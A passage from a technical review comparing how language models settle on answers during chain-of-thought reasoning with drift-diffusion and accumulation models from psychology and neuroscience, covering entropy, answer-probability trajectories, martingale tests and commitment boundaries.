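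The opposing view is that the reasoning branches at these words, as the name "forking tokens" implies. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* supports this with an experiment that varied sampling randomness separately for high-entropy and low-entropy tokens. Raising it at the high-entropy tokens gave much better results than raising it at the others, which could turn the output into nonsense. So the model can vary its choices at these points without ruining the output, and some of those choices do affect the route. A "Wait" may begin a correction that changes the answer. But two routes can lead to the same answer, and the entropy at the fork doesn't show whether they do.

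Researchers have tried to filter out the irrelevant choices. *ARES* (2025) counts a high-entropy token only if it is on a list of words that a GPT model judged relevant to reasoning. That list includes "however" and "thus", so the filter still admits choices of wording that don't affect the answer. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews this work and finds no agreement on what token entropy captures. It cites one group that found the entropy of trace tokens entirely uninformative and preferred the entropy of the first answer token. A falling entropy curve therefore can't be read as evidence building up for an answer, although trace uncertainty might still help predict errors, since hesitant wording might accompany them.

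### Entropy has no sign

Answer entropy avoids the problem of wording, but it doesn't show which answer is ahead. With two answers, entropy depends only on how far the probabilities are from an even split, so it discards the sign of the accumulated evidence. For example, if a model gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B 10%, the entropy is 0.325 nats, and it is the same if the probabilities are swapped. The log-odds of A, however, change from +2.2 to −2.2.

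Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues therefore propose recording the whole distribution over answers at each point, which they call an answer-distribution trajectory. They prove that it contains more information than either the final answer or the entropy curve. Both can be computed from the distributions, but different trajectories can share the same final answer or the same entropy curve. For example, a model that gives answer A a 90% probability throughout ends with the same answer as one that moves from 10% to 40% to 90%. A model that stays at 90% has the same entropy curve as one that stays at 10%.

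Their proof treats the two summaries separately, but using both together doesn't help either. Suppose one model's probability for A falls from 90% to 50% and returns to 90%, while another's rises from 10% through 50% to 90%. Both end at A with entropies of 0.325, 0.693 and 0.325 nats, even though only the second switched answers.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues summarise each trajectory along four dimensions:

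- Exploration is the effective number of answers in contention, averaged over the trace. It equals e raised to the power of the entropy in nats, so an even split between two answers counts as 2 and a 90/10 split as about 1.4.
- Revision counts how often the leading answer changes, and how often an earlier leader returns.
- Motion adds up the probability that shifts between answers from one checkpoint to the next. One ratio shows whether the movement is spread evenly over the trace or concentrated in a few steps. Another, directness, divides the distance between start and end by the total movement. In the example above, it is 0 for the model that wavered and 1 for the model that changed its mind.
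- Commitment is the point after which one answer stays at or above a set probability, which is 80% in their experiments. This is stricter than requiring only that the preferred answer no longer changes.

With an answer key, they can also classify traces by when the correct answer was in the lead. Their categories combine as follows.

| When the correct answer leads | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
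| --- | --- | --- |
| Throughout | Stable success | Stochastic miss |
| At the end but not the start | Rescue | Stochastic miss |
| At the start and end, but not throughout | Detour success | Stochastic miss |
| At the start but not the end | Fragile success | Escape |
| Only in between | Fragile success | Failed rescue |
| Never | Fragile success | Never discovered |

Stochastic misses and fragile successes arise because the model randomly samples its final answer. When the most likely answer has a probability of 60%, the model still gives a different one four times in ten.

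### Sixteen models

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues applied these measures to sixteen open models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, on school mathematics, competition algebra and multiple-choice science questions. Models with similar accuracy often had quite different mixtures of success and failure types. Two models could have similar entropy curves on the same question but different leading answers in their traces, one correct and the other wrong. So the ambiguity in the proof also occurs in practice.

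On every measure, traces varied more within one model and task than between models or between tasks. Differences between individual traces made up nearly two-thirds of the variance in the time of commitment. This variation could help identify unreliable answers one trace at a time, but some of it must come from the measurement, because the paper computes everything from sets of 16 samples. If a model's true probabilities stayed at 50/50 between two answers, two successive sets of 16 would still differ in which answer leads, or in whether there is a tie, about 64% of the time. The count of revisions would then be high even though the probabilities never changed. Averages for commitment also leave out every trace that never commits.

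The most accurate combinations of model and task had fewer answers in contention, changed their leading answer less often and committed earlier than the average for their task. The combinations with the shortest traces had more answers in contention and changed their leading answer more often. The paper concludes that the best profile depends on the goal, but this comparison is weak support because few users would accept such low accuracy in exchange for shorter traces. The short traces averaged 56 tokens and 18.6% accuracy, against 240 tokens and 78.8% for the accurate group.

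Across six matched pairs of models, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with fewer changes in the leading answer and earlier commitment. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, delayed commitment, so the trajectories depend on the sampling settings as well as the model. They also cover only short reasoning, up to 600 tokens, and only one of the sixteen models was a specialised reasoning model. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues leave open whether the extra information improves error prediction.

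### Matching the diffusion model part by part

An early attempt to apply the diffusion model to language models mainly borrowed its vocabulary. Na, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-like Translation Strategy*, built a system called Thinker-DDM that chooses among translations of a sentence. It starts with the difference in quality score between translations by GPT-3.5 and Microsoft Translator, which they call the drift. It then has GPT-3.5 retranslate the sentence under a series of different instructions and adds each new score difference, which they call diffusion, until the total crosses a bound that shrinks by about 18% each round. In the standard model, the first quantity would be a starting point and the later ones evidence. The scores come from a separate quality-rating program, so Thinker-DDM is a rule for when to stop producing translations and doesn't describe uncertainty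 inside GPT-3.5.

The table extends the earlier substitutes for evidence and time to the whole diffusion model and adds where each match fails.

| Part of the model | Measurable counterpart | Where the match fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accumulated evidence | Log-odds of the two leading answers | The leading pair can change during a trace |
| Time | Tokens or reasoning steps | Some tokens settle the question and others do nothing |
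| Drift | Average change in log-odds per token | It varies with the text already written |
| Noise | Variation between traces for one question | It depends on the sampling temperature |
| Starting point | Log-odds of a forced answer before any reasoning | Option letters and formatting can bias it |
| Bound | Log-odds at commitment | Commitment is visible only in hindsight |
| Non-decision time | Tokens that restate the question or format the answer | Researchers must judge which tokens these are |

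The bound's counterpart in a language model is especially uncertain. In the moving-dots task, a person presses a key, and the experimenter treats the key press as the end of the decision. A language model may keep writing long after its answer has settled, so the end of the trace doesn't reliably mark when the evidence became sufficient.

The choice between forced answers and resampling also strongly affects drift. The resampled probability of an answer averages over all the ways the reasoning could continue. Before each token, it equals the average of its possible values after that token, weighted by the probability of each token. So if a model gets a question right 70% of the time, the resampled probability of the right answer, averaged over many traces, stays at 70% throughout. Single traces move towards 0 or 100%, but the average has no drift, however easy the question. If a researcher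 sorts the traces by their final answers, one group will rise and the other will fall, but the same sorting would create apparent drift in a random walk without drift.

Forced answers do not have this property. On the larger of Ballon and colleagues' two benchmarks, forced-answer accuracy rose from 40.4–50.4% before reasoning to 61.1–79.4% at the end. Forced answers are therefore the better candidate for evidence accumulated so far.

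Resampled log-odds have another misleading feature. By Bayes' rule, each new token changes them by exactly

ln [P(token | text so far, final answer A) / P(token | text so far, final answer B)]

This has the form of Wald's sum, including the correction for observations that depend on one another. But the formula holds for any system that generates text one token at a time, whatever happens inside it. The tokens are evidence about which answer the model will give, and that answer may be wrong. Finding that resampled log-odds add up in this way therefore confirms a rule of probability but doesn't show whether the model accumulates evidence. The diffusion model's specific predictions about errors and timing also require increments that are independent of one another, a steady drift, and a bound that ends the process.

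Reasoning traces are unlikely to supply such increments, because the model itself writes the text that would serve as evidence. In the moving-dots task, the dots move in the same way whatever the viewer believes. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes a language model as first sampling a hypothesis and then writing reasoning conditioned on it, which makes text contradicting the hypothesis improbable. If so, an early lead would reinforce itself, as in an accumulator with a negative leak, and confidence could grow without independent support. The paper presents this as an idealisation, and it can't be a complete account, because most of the accuracy gain that Ballon and colleagues measured came from questions where the forced answer changed from wrong to right as the reasoning went on.

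Finally, a mathematics problem may have an unlimited number of possible answers, not just two. Even race models need a list of the possible answers before accumulation starts. Ballon and colleagues have such a list because they use multiple-choice questions with four to ten options. In an open-ended problem, the correct answer may have almost no probability until the model carries out the calculation that produces it, and it would have no accumulator until then.

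## Why would the path say more than the confidence at the end?

If a reasoning trace worked like the simplest drift-diffusion model, the final uncertainty value would predict the answer's reliability as well as the whole trajectory does. The trajectory adds information only if one of that model's assumptions fails or the final value is poorly measured.

### Slow decisions

Suppose the drift has the same known strength, v, on every question, and only its direction varies. The log-odds of the leading answer are then 2vx/s², where x is the accumulated evidence in its favour and s is the size of the noise. The formula doesn't include time, and every decision ends with x at the bound, so every decision has the same chance of being right. Neither the final value nor the duration can then distinguish right decisions from wrong ones. With v, s and the bound all equal to 1, the chance of being right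 is always 88.1%.

In practice, some questions are harder than others, and then time matters. Suppose the drift stays constant within a question but varies between questions, following a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation k. Positive drift means that answer A is right and negative drift means that B is. After accumulating x in favour of A by time t, a decision-maker should give A the probability

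confidence = Φ(xk / (s√(s² + k²t)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which maps 0 to 50% and 1 to 84%. With k = s = 1 and x = 1.5, confidence falls from 86% at t = 1 to 69% at t = 8. A slow climb suggests weak drift, and when drift is weak, noise can easily push the total to the wrong side.

*Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) describes two opposing effects of decision time on accuracy. A late decision rests on more information, which should make it more accurate. But the decision-maker chooses when to stop and tends to stop early when the question is easy, so late decisions are more often about hard questions. In the model that the paper builds on, the second effect is stronger, so slower decisions are less accurate.

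In *A theory of decision-making using diffusion-to-bound models*, Schustek and Moreno-Bote (2014) use one theory to derive that confidence falls with time when people answer freely but rises with time when the experimenter fixes it. When the time is fixed, there is no bound, so the total keeps growing. In the example above, a total one standard deviation from zero gives a confidence of 0.84 at t = 1 and 0.98 at t = 4. So if language models accumulate evidence, forced answers should become more confident as the cut comes later, while traces that run long without being cut should end in less reliable answers.

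*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) shows that if earlier decisions are more accurate, the option chosen most often also takes less time to choose on average. In self-consistency, where a model answers the same question many times, the majority answer should then come from shorter traces than the minority answers.

### The shape of the path

For anyone hoping to use trajectories, the theory has an awkward consequence. Divide a path into short steps, each lasting δt and moving the total by δx. If the drift is v, the probability of a step is proportional to

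exp(−(δx − vδt)² / (2s²δt))

Expanding the square and multiplying over all the steps gives exp(vx/s² − v²t/(2s²)), times a factor that doesn't involve v. The path's end point x and duration t therefore contain all its evidence about the drift, which makes them sufficient statistics. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014) prove in *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making* that this holds for any distribution of drift across questions and any shape of bound.

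For example, one path may climb steadily to 1.5 by t = 8, while another first drops to −1 and then recovers to 1.5 by the same time. Confidence should be 0.69 in both cases. When the drift is constant, the drop is only noise, even though it looks like serious doubt.

If a trajectory's shape predicts errors even after controlling for its final value and length, that counts against the simplest accumulation model. The drift may change along the way. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014), in *Optimal decision-making with time-varying evidence reliability*, note that earlier theory assumed constant reliability within each decision, and they work out the best behaviour without that assumption. If the first half of a trace contains real evidence and the second half only noise, a raw total of 1.5 is stronger evidence when it comes from the first half. But if the total weighted each step correctly,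 the path would again add no information.

The final state may also include more than one number. In a race model, confidence should depend on how close the losing accumulators came, as well as on the winner. When Drugowitsch and colleagues simulated the diffusion model, accuracy at a given decision time correlated almost perfectly with confidence on single trials, but in a race between two accumulators the correlation was about 0.18. The missing information is the loser's final state, which a researcher could recover by recording the final probabilities of all the answers.

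The least interesting explanation is that the readout is noisy. If a model's true probability of giving an answer is 80%, an estimate from 16 continuations has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Averaging the last four checkpoints would halve this error, provided the true probability hardly changes between them. The averaged trajectory could then predict errors better than the last checkpoint, even though the path contains no extra information. A researcher can test this by running many more continuations at the last checkpoint and checking whether the trajectory's advantage disappears.

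### Confidence in people

Calder-Travis and colleagues tested this theory in people and registered their predictions in advance. They analysed data from 48 participants, who judged which of two flickering clouds contained more dots on average and then rated their confidence. The number of dots changed every 50 milliseconds, so the experimenters knew how much evidence each moment provided. In half the blocks people answered when they were ready, and in the other half they waited for the dots to disappear.

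If people who answer when ready decide once their accumulated evidence reaches a bound, the total is always at the bound when they decide. The evidence that led to the decision should therefore have little effect on their confidence once the analysis allows for response time. Evidence from the last few hundred milliseconds before the key press arrives too late to influence the choice, but it can still change confidence. People who have to wait need no bound, so early evidence should affect their confidence more. The results agreed with both predictions. Confidence also fell with response time when people answered freely, and more steeply than when they had to wait. All four registered tests succeeded.

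Researchers could run a similar test on language models. If a bound triggers commitment, then among traces that commit at the same point, evidence from before that point should have little effect on the final confidence, while later evidence should still affect it.

People didn't use time correctly, however. When they had to wait, longer displays made them more accurate but not measurably more confident. Calder-Travis and colleagues compared ten versions of the diffusion model, and the best ones computed confidence from

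x / (1 − γ + γt)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly time reduces confidence. Time enters here without a square root because they assume that drift varies around a typical strength, not around zero. In the version that best described most participants, the drift didn't vary between trials at all, so γ should have been zero. People nevertheless discounted slow decisions as if it did vary. A language model's stated confidence could likewise give time the wrong weight. Trace length would then improve on it, even if the shape of the path added nothing.

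### What calibration leaves out

Sufficiency is a special case of a more general result about ideal confidence, which is the probability that an answer is right given everything in its trace. No feature of the trace can improve on this probability, because it already takes every feature into account. For example, answers with an ideal confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time, whether their traces waver or stay steady.

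A trajectory can add a great deal to even perfectly calibrated confidence if that confidence doesn't reflect much of what is in the trace. In the earlier example, a model states 70% for every answer and is right 70% of the time. Suppose its leading answer changes late in half its traces, and its final answers are right 50% of the time in those traces and 90% of the time in the rest. Final confidence then has an AUROC of 0.5, while predicting correctness from whether the leading answer changed late gives 0.74.

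Even an ideal decision-maker's confidence can improve with information from outside the trace. Drugowitsch and colleagues show that an ideal decision-maker who can't tell how hard a question is will look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When the dots move entirely at random, accuracy is 50%, but noise still pushes the accumulated evidence to a bound, so confidence ends above 50%. Miscalibration on one difficult benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a model used its own evidence badly.

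### Beliefs without a predictable direction

Ideal confidence also can't move in a predictable direction. If someone gives a claim a 60% probability but expects to give it 70% tomorrow, they have reason to raise it today. Ideal confidence may rise or fall, but its expected future value equals its present value. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

This is consistent with drift, because only an observer who knows the answer can see the drift. The earlier coin lands heads with probability 0.6 or 0.4. If the two are equally likely at the start, a head raises the probability that it is the 0.6 coin to 60%, and a tail lowers it to 40%. If it really is the 0.6 coin, the average after one toss is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%, so the belief drifts towards the truth. If it is the 0.4 coin, the average is 48%, which is also a drift towards the truth. Someone who doesn't know which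 coin it is expects 50%, the same as before the toss.

If a model's probabilities are rational beliefs about which answer is correct, the martingale property implies that the path adds nothing to the final confidence. Suppose the probability of the final answer rises from 30% to 80% in one trace and falls from 95% to 80% in another. Under rational beliefs, both answers are right 80% of the time. If answers with rising probabilities are right more often than those with falling ones, the model has responded too little to its evidence, and the direction of the path can help correct its final confidence. If they are right less often, the model has overreacted.

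The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used this property to derive a test based on how much a belief moves. If a belief b is rational, its squared changes add up, on average, to the reduction in b(1 − b) between the start and the end. For a belief that starts at 50% and ends in certainty, that reduction is 0.25. The squared changes along a single path can add up to much more than this, but if the average across many paths does too, the beliefs are swinging too widely.

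Sampling noise makes this test difficult to apply to resampled answers. If the true probability stayed at 50% throughout, there should be no movement, but with 16 continuations at each checkpoint, noise would add about 0.03 to the sum at every interval, or 0.47 over 15 intervals. That is nearly twice the movement expected from a belief that goes from complete uncertainty to certainty.

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) applied a simpler test to language models. They measured how strongly a model's current belief predicts its next change of belief. The score is the slope of that relationship, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A score of 0.1 means that for every 10 points higher a belief starts, its next change is one point more positive. They call a positive score belief entrenchment.

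They tested six models on forecasting questions, disputed opinions and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. With chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the academic papers and 0.103 for the opinions. Telling the models to think critically hardly changed the overall average. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

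A positive score doesn't have to mean entrenchment. Suppose a model starts at 60% on claims that are true 80% of the time, and at 40% on claims that are true 20% of the time. Good reasoning would raise the first belief and lower the second, which would produce a positive score. He and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation in forecasting, where combinations of model, prompt and method with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions. They couldn't show the same for the academic papers. Because they compared whole combinations, their results also don't show that the score can identify a single wrong answer.

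Another problem is that GPT-4o estimated the models' beliefs by reading each stage of the reasoning and assigning it a probability. If models write tentatively at first and firmly at the end, its estimates could become more extreme even if only the style changed. Other judges, including two people, largely agreed with GPT-4o, but they read the same text, so the style could have influenced them too.

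### When falling entropy means progress

Many methods track answer entropy, not belief in a particular answer. As entropy doesn't show which answer is ahead, a model can become more certain while moving away from the truth. Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state what must hold for falling entropy to indicate progress:

E[ln(p after / p before) | answer entropy falls] > 0

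Here p is the probability of the correct answer before and after a piece of reasoning, and E is the average over questions and traces. Individual steps may lower p, and the assumption does not cover steps that leave entropy unchanged or raise it.

This assumption depends on questions where the right answer is already ahead. Suppose a model is evenly split between a right and a wrong answer, then moves to 90% on one of them. Entropy falls by the same amount either way. But the logarithm of the right answer's probability rises by 0.59 if the model moves to the right answer and falls by 1.61 if it moves to the wrong one, so about 73% of such moves must be towards the right answer to keep the average logarithm from falling. With resampled probabilities, only half can be, because the average probability has to stay at 50%. With only two answers, a small step lowers entropy exactly when the leading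 answer gains, so falling entropy indicates progress only if the leading answer is usually correct.

Training could cause this. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues prove that if reasoning predicts the answer that follows it in the training text, a model that imitates the text closely enough will also write reasoning that predicts its own answer. That answer may still be wrong. They argue that general pretraining doesn't guarantee correctness, that fine-tuning on correct worked solutions links the reasoning to correct answers, and that reinforcement learning strengthens this link by rewarding success. They don't derive the assumption from any of these training methods.

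Testing the assumption directly would take too much computation, so the researchers instead calculated the correlation within each trace between answer entropy and −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. The correlation is positive when entropy falls as the correct answer becomes more probable. A high correlation shows that the two move together within a trace, but not that the trajectory predicts errors better than its last value does. The researchers tested sixteen open models, including six pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The table gives the average correlations for these pairs on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder competition algebra (MATH).

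| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | MATH, base | MATH, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |

Tuning raised the correlation in every pair on both tasks. But the two Qwen base models already had high correlations on GSM8K, so a high correlation doesn't always require a separate tuning stage.

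On MATH, nine of the sixteen models had negative correlations. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues attribute this to problems that are too hard for the models. That fits the argument about the leading answer, but it doesn't easily explain the lowest value, −0.77, which came from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the only model in the set that they class as specialised for reasoning. A 600-token limit may be partly responsible, because the experiment counted every output without a readable answer as the same "null" answer. If most continuations hit the limit before giving an answer, they would all be counted as null, and entropy would fall while the correct answer became less probable. Base models that don't format their answers properly could have the same problem.

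Two further experiments support parts of the account. Shuffling the tokens of the reasoning reduced the correlation to about zero or below in all four models tested, from 0.80 to 0.02 in the DeepSeek model, so the effect depends on the order of the text and not just its length. Fine-tuning the base Gemma-2-2B on worked GSM8K solutions turned its correlation from negative to positive. This is the most direct evidence that training matters, but it comes from one small model tested on the same kind of problem it was trained on. The fine-tuning also taught the model to write its answers in a standard format.

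## Does a model settle on its answer gradually or suddenly?

If a language model accumulates evidence in small steps, the log-odds of its answer should climb steadily over many sentences of reasoning. The most detailed measurements seem to show sudden jumps, but they use probabilities, and a steady climb in log-odds can look like a jump in probability.

### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues forced three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B) to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. The tasks were competition mathematics (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). Each time, they recorded the model's answer and measured its confidence by the probability of the answer's first token.

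On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's confidence clustered near its value before any reasoning and near its value after the full trace. The largest gain in confidence from a single sentence was a median of 4.6 times the second largest gain in the same trace (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9). The researchers concluded that in most traces a single sentence takes the model from no firm answer to its final one, and they call this sentence the commitment boundary.

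The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace's tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, almost all confident forced answers after the boundary matched the final answer, so the boundary usually lies close to where the model commits to its answer. Words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the boundary as before it. Hesitant wording therefore doesn't show that the answer is still open, which matters when judging whether the later text faithfully reflects the model's reasoning.

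Scalena and colleagues then tested whether the text on each side of the boundary affects the answer. They took AIME traces from gpt-oss-20b and changed some of the numbers by 1 to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed 50%, the figures were 27% for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

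The model could recover more easily from changes to the later text. When the researchers changed numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no chance to notice and repair the error. When they changed numbers after the boundary, they left the earlier text intact, and the model could still work out the answer from there. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, so the later text has some influence.

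In some traces, the model gives an answer different from its final one with fairly high confidence before the boundary. The paper calls this a mid-guess. In the MATH-500 traces of gpt-oss-20b, mid-guesses had an average probability of 0.69. Traces with at least one mid-guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Separate traces for the same problem shared most of their mid-guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

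Independent noise in each trace would not produce so much agreement. Some mid-guesses may be intermediate results that the model reports because it has to answer too early. For example, when Gemma was forced to answer early, it gave 21 for a problem where it later wrote the final answer as 21 + 56 − 7 = 70.

The researchers also trained a probe to recognise from the model's activations when the answer had settled. On MATH-500, it fired at the boundary sentence or shortly afterwards in 92% of gpt-oss-20b's traces, but exactly at that sentence in only 27%. The probe isn't independent evidence of a sudden change, because its training labels came from the same forced answers. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read the carries in multi-digit addition from a model's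 activations, but swapping the relevant activations between problems produced the predicted answer in at most 12.5% of cases.

### Do jumps in probability show a sudden decision?

Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning clearly helped, excluding those where the model was right without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. They also excluded traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one, which was true of 57% of gemma's AIME traces. The ratio of 4.6 comes from 3,119 of the roughly 8,000 traces that gpt-oss-20b wrote for MATH-500. Because these traces all start with low confidence and end with high confidence, the selection partly explains the two clusters.

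In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also forced an answer after every sentence, but without this filter. Averaged over their datasets, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the answer never changed. Datta and colleagues recorded only the top answer at each point, so they would have missed any rise in the model's confidence in an unchanged answer.

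They also found about three brief flips per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions, in which the answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences. Log-odds that hover near zero would produce these flips, as would random variation in the forced answers, but a single jump would not.

Even a gradual sequence has a largest gain, so the existence of a boundary doesn't show that the model settled suddenly. The ratio of the largest gain to the second largest is better evidence. If the gains were 30 random draws from a bell curve, that ratio would typically be only about 1.2.

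But a steady change in log-odds can look sudden when it is expressed in probabilities. If the log-odds rise steadily through −6, −2, 2 and 6, the probabilities are 0.2%, 11.9%, 88.1% and 99.8%, and the middle increase is 6.5 times as large as each of the others. The probability scale can also produce the two clusters, because log-odds that climb steadily from −10 to 10 give probabilities between 10% and 90% only 22% of the time.

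The ratio still limits how gradual the climb can be. It depends on where the steps fall, since log-odds of −4, 0 and 4 give two equal gains in probability. If that position is random and every sentence adds the same amount, a median ratio of 4.6 requires about 6 units of log-odds per sentence, enough to take the total in the coin example from one bound to the other in a single sentence. Uneven steps would allow a slower average climb, because a large step is more likely than a small one to cross zero. A long climb in small, similar steps doesn't fit these traces, at least around the point where the probability changes.

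The climb may have started earlier, when the probability was too small to notice. Log-odds can rise from −20 to −8 while the probability stays below 0.04%. The change could also be gradual within the boundary sentence, and the researchers would have missed it because they took no measurements between its tokens.

### The same analysis in log-odds

If evidence accumulates, the log-odds of the final answer should be rising well before the boundary. If the answer depends on one decisive result, a single gain should far exceed all the others in log-odds too, and the question's difficulty should affect only the timing of that gain.

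To tell whether a model settles on its answer gradually or suddenly, a researcher would have to track the probability of one answer throughout the reasoning. The main text of *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* defines confidence as the probability of the most probable token, whichever answer it belongs to, while an appendix uses the probability of the first token of the final answer. Under the main-text definition, a large gain in confidence could reflect an intermediate guess rather than the final answer.

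Lining up traces at their largest gain is also misleading, because even a random walk will appear to jump there. The fair comparison is with simulated random walks lined up in the same way. Log-odds also exaggerate small changes in probability near certainty. Going from 99.9% to 99.999% adds 4.6 units, slightly more than going from 10% to 90%.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, computed the log-odds of "yes" against "no" at every token before the model's verdict, but only in very short traces. Qwen3-4B had to say, for example, whether the sum of four numbers was even, in a fixed format with the verdict at the end. The researchers counted the model as committed once the log-odds favoured its eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of at least 88%) and the preference never changed afterwards.

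On average, the model committed 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict when judging whether a sum was even, and 31 tokens before it when judging whether one sum was larger than another. Raising the threshold delayed commitment, so in at least some traces the log-odds didn't pass every threshold in a single jump. This is weak evidence for a gradual climb, because two jumps would also produce a delay.

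The type of question may matter as much as the model. In the even-or-odd task, a running total gives no evidence about whether the full sum will be even until the last number is added, so evidence can't build up gradually. In the comparison task, a large first sum already favours one answer. That might explain why the model committed earlier, though some of its early preferences were wrong. It answered all of the even-or-odd questions correctly but only 84% of the comparisons.

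Researchers could also borrow a test from neuroscience. *Single-trial latent neural population dynamics in frontal eye field during decisions* describes fitting hidden Markov models, which represent a process as moves between distinct states, to neural activity during individual decisions. Many states with smooth transitions suggest accumulation, while a few states with abrupt transitions suggest steps. In that study, the recordings supported many states.

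### How sudden steps average into a ramp

An average over many traces can rise gradually even when every trace changes suddenly. Suppose each of ten traces jumps from a probability of 10% to 90%, one after the first sentence, one after the second, and so on. Their average rises by 8 percentage points per sentence. The rising forced-answer accuracy that Ballon and colleagues measured is also an average over traces, so it is consistent with either gradual or sudden changes in individual traces.

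Examining single traces avoids the problem. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that in the most accurate combinations of model and task, probability moved in fewer, larger steps than the task average, though noise from their sampling also affects this measure.

Averages also change when traces finish at different times, because finished traces drop out. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) forced a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to answer every 512 tokens. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the traces still running fell by 8.3 percentage points, which could suggest that the model was gradually switching from correct to incorrect answers.

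The traces that continued became more accurate. Zhou and colleagues compared the same traces at the start and end of each interval and found gains that added up to 8.5 points. Average accuracy still fell because the traces that finished early were correct more often than the rest, and losing them lowered the average by 16.8 points.

### Ramps and steps in neurons

Neuroscientists have had the same dispute about LIP, the brain area where average firing rates ramp up before a choice. In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) asked whether firing rates also ramp up on single trials.

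Latimer and colleagues fitted two models to the activity of 40 neurons. The firing rate drifted noisily towards a bound in the first model, while in the second, the stepping model, it jumped once, at a random time, to a high or a low level. The stepping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better. They acknowledged that the population as a whole could still ramp if different neurons stepped at different times within the same trial.

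Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, objected that the comparison was unfair because the stepping model could jump at any time, whereas the diffusion model had to start accumulating at a fixed time. They estimated that the monkey might have integrated evidence for only 70 to 310 milliseconds of a trial lasting 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, so the true starting time could vary a lot. Latimer's own simulations also showed that the method could favour steps even when simulated neurons followed a diffusion process.

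Shadlen and colleagues' other argument came from a task in which monkeys saw a series of shapes, each carrying a known amount of evidence. The firing rate changed a little with each shape, according to the strength and direction of its evidence. If each neuron's firing rate stepped only once, later shapes should have had less effect, because more neurons would already have stepped. They report that this didn't happen.

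Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016) replied in *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* that they had claimed only that the stepping model gave a better statistical description of most of the neurons. Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) then added a baseline firing rate and a nonlinear output to the ramping model in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*. This version accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model, but for many neurons it needed so much noise that its paths were hard to distinguish from steps.

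In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once and combined their activity into one signal, which let them observe single decisions. On single trials, this signal wandered up and down instead of rising smoothly or jumping in a step. The variation between trials grew over time, and the correlations between earlier and later values were close to those of a diffusion process.

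According to *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, LIP and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements, have similar average activity during the moving-dots task, but their activity changes over time in different ways on single trials. The superior colliculus also produces a large burst of activity about 150 milliseconds before the eyes move. Evidence can therefore accumulate gradually in one brain area while activity changes abruptly in another.

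Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, found both gradual and sudden changes in rats judging pulses of sound. The rats' neural activity at first depended mostly on incoming evidence, then rapidly switched to depending mostly on its own internal dynamics. Only evidence from before the switch affected the rats' choices. Similarly, number changes mattered more before the commitment boundary than after it.

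The debate about neurons took years partly because a single neuron's spikes are a noisy measure of its firing rate. With an open language model, researchers can compute the exact probability of an answer at every token, so they don't need to average across traces.

### Hidden states that drift and switch

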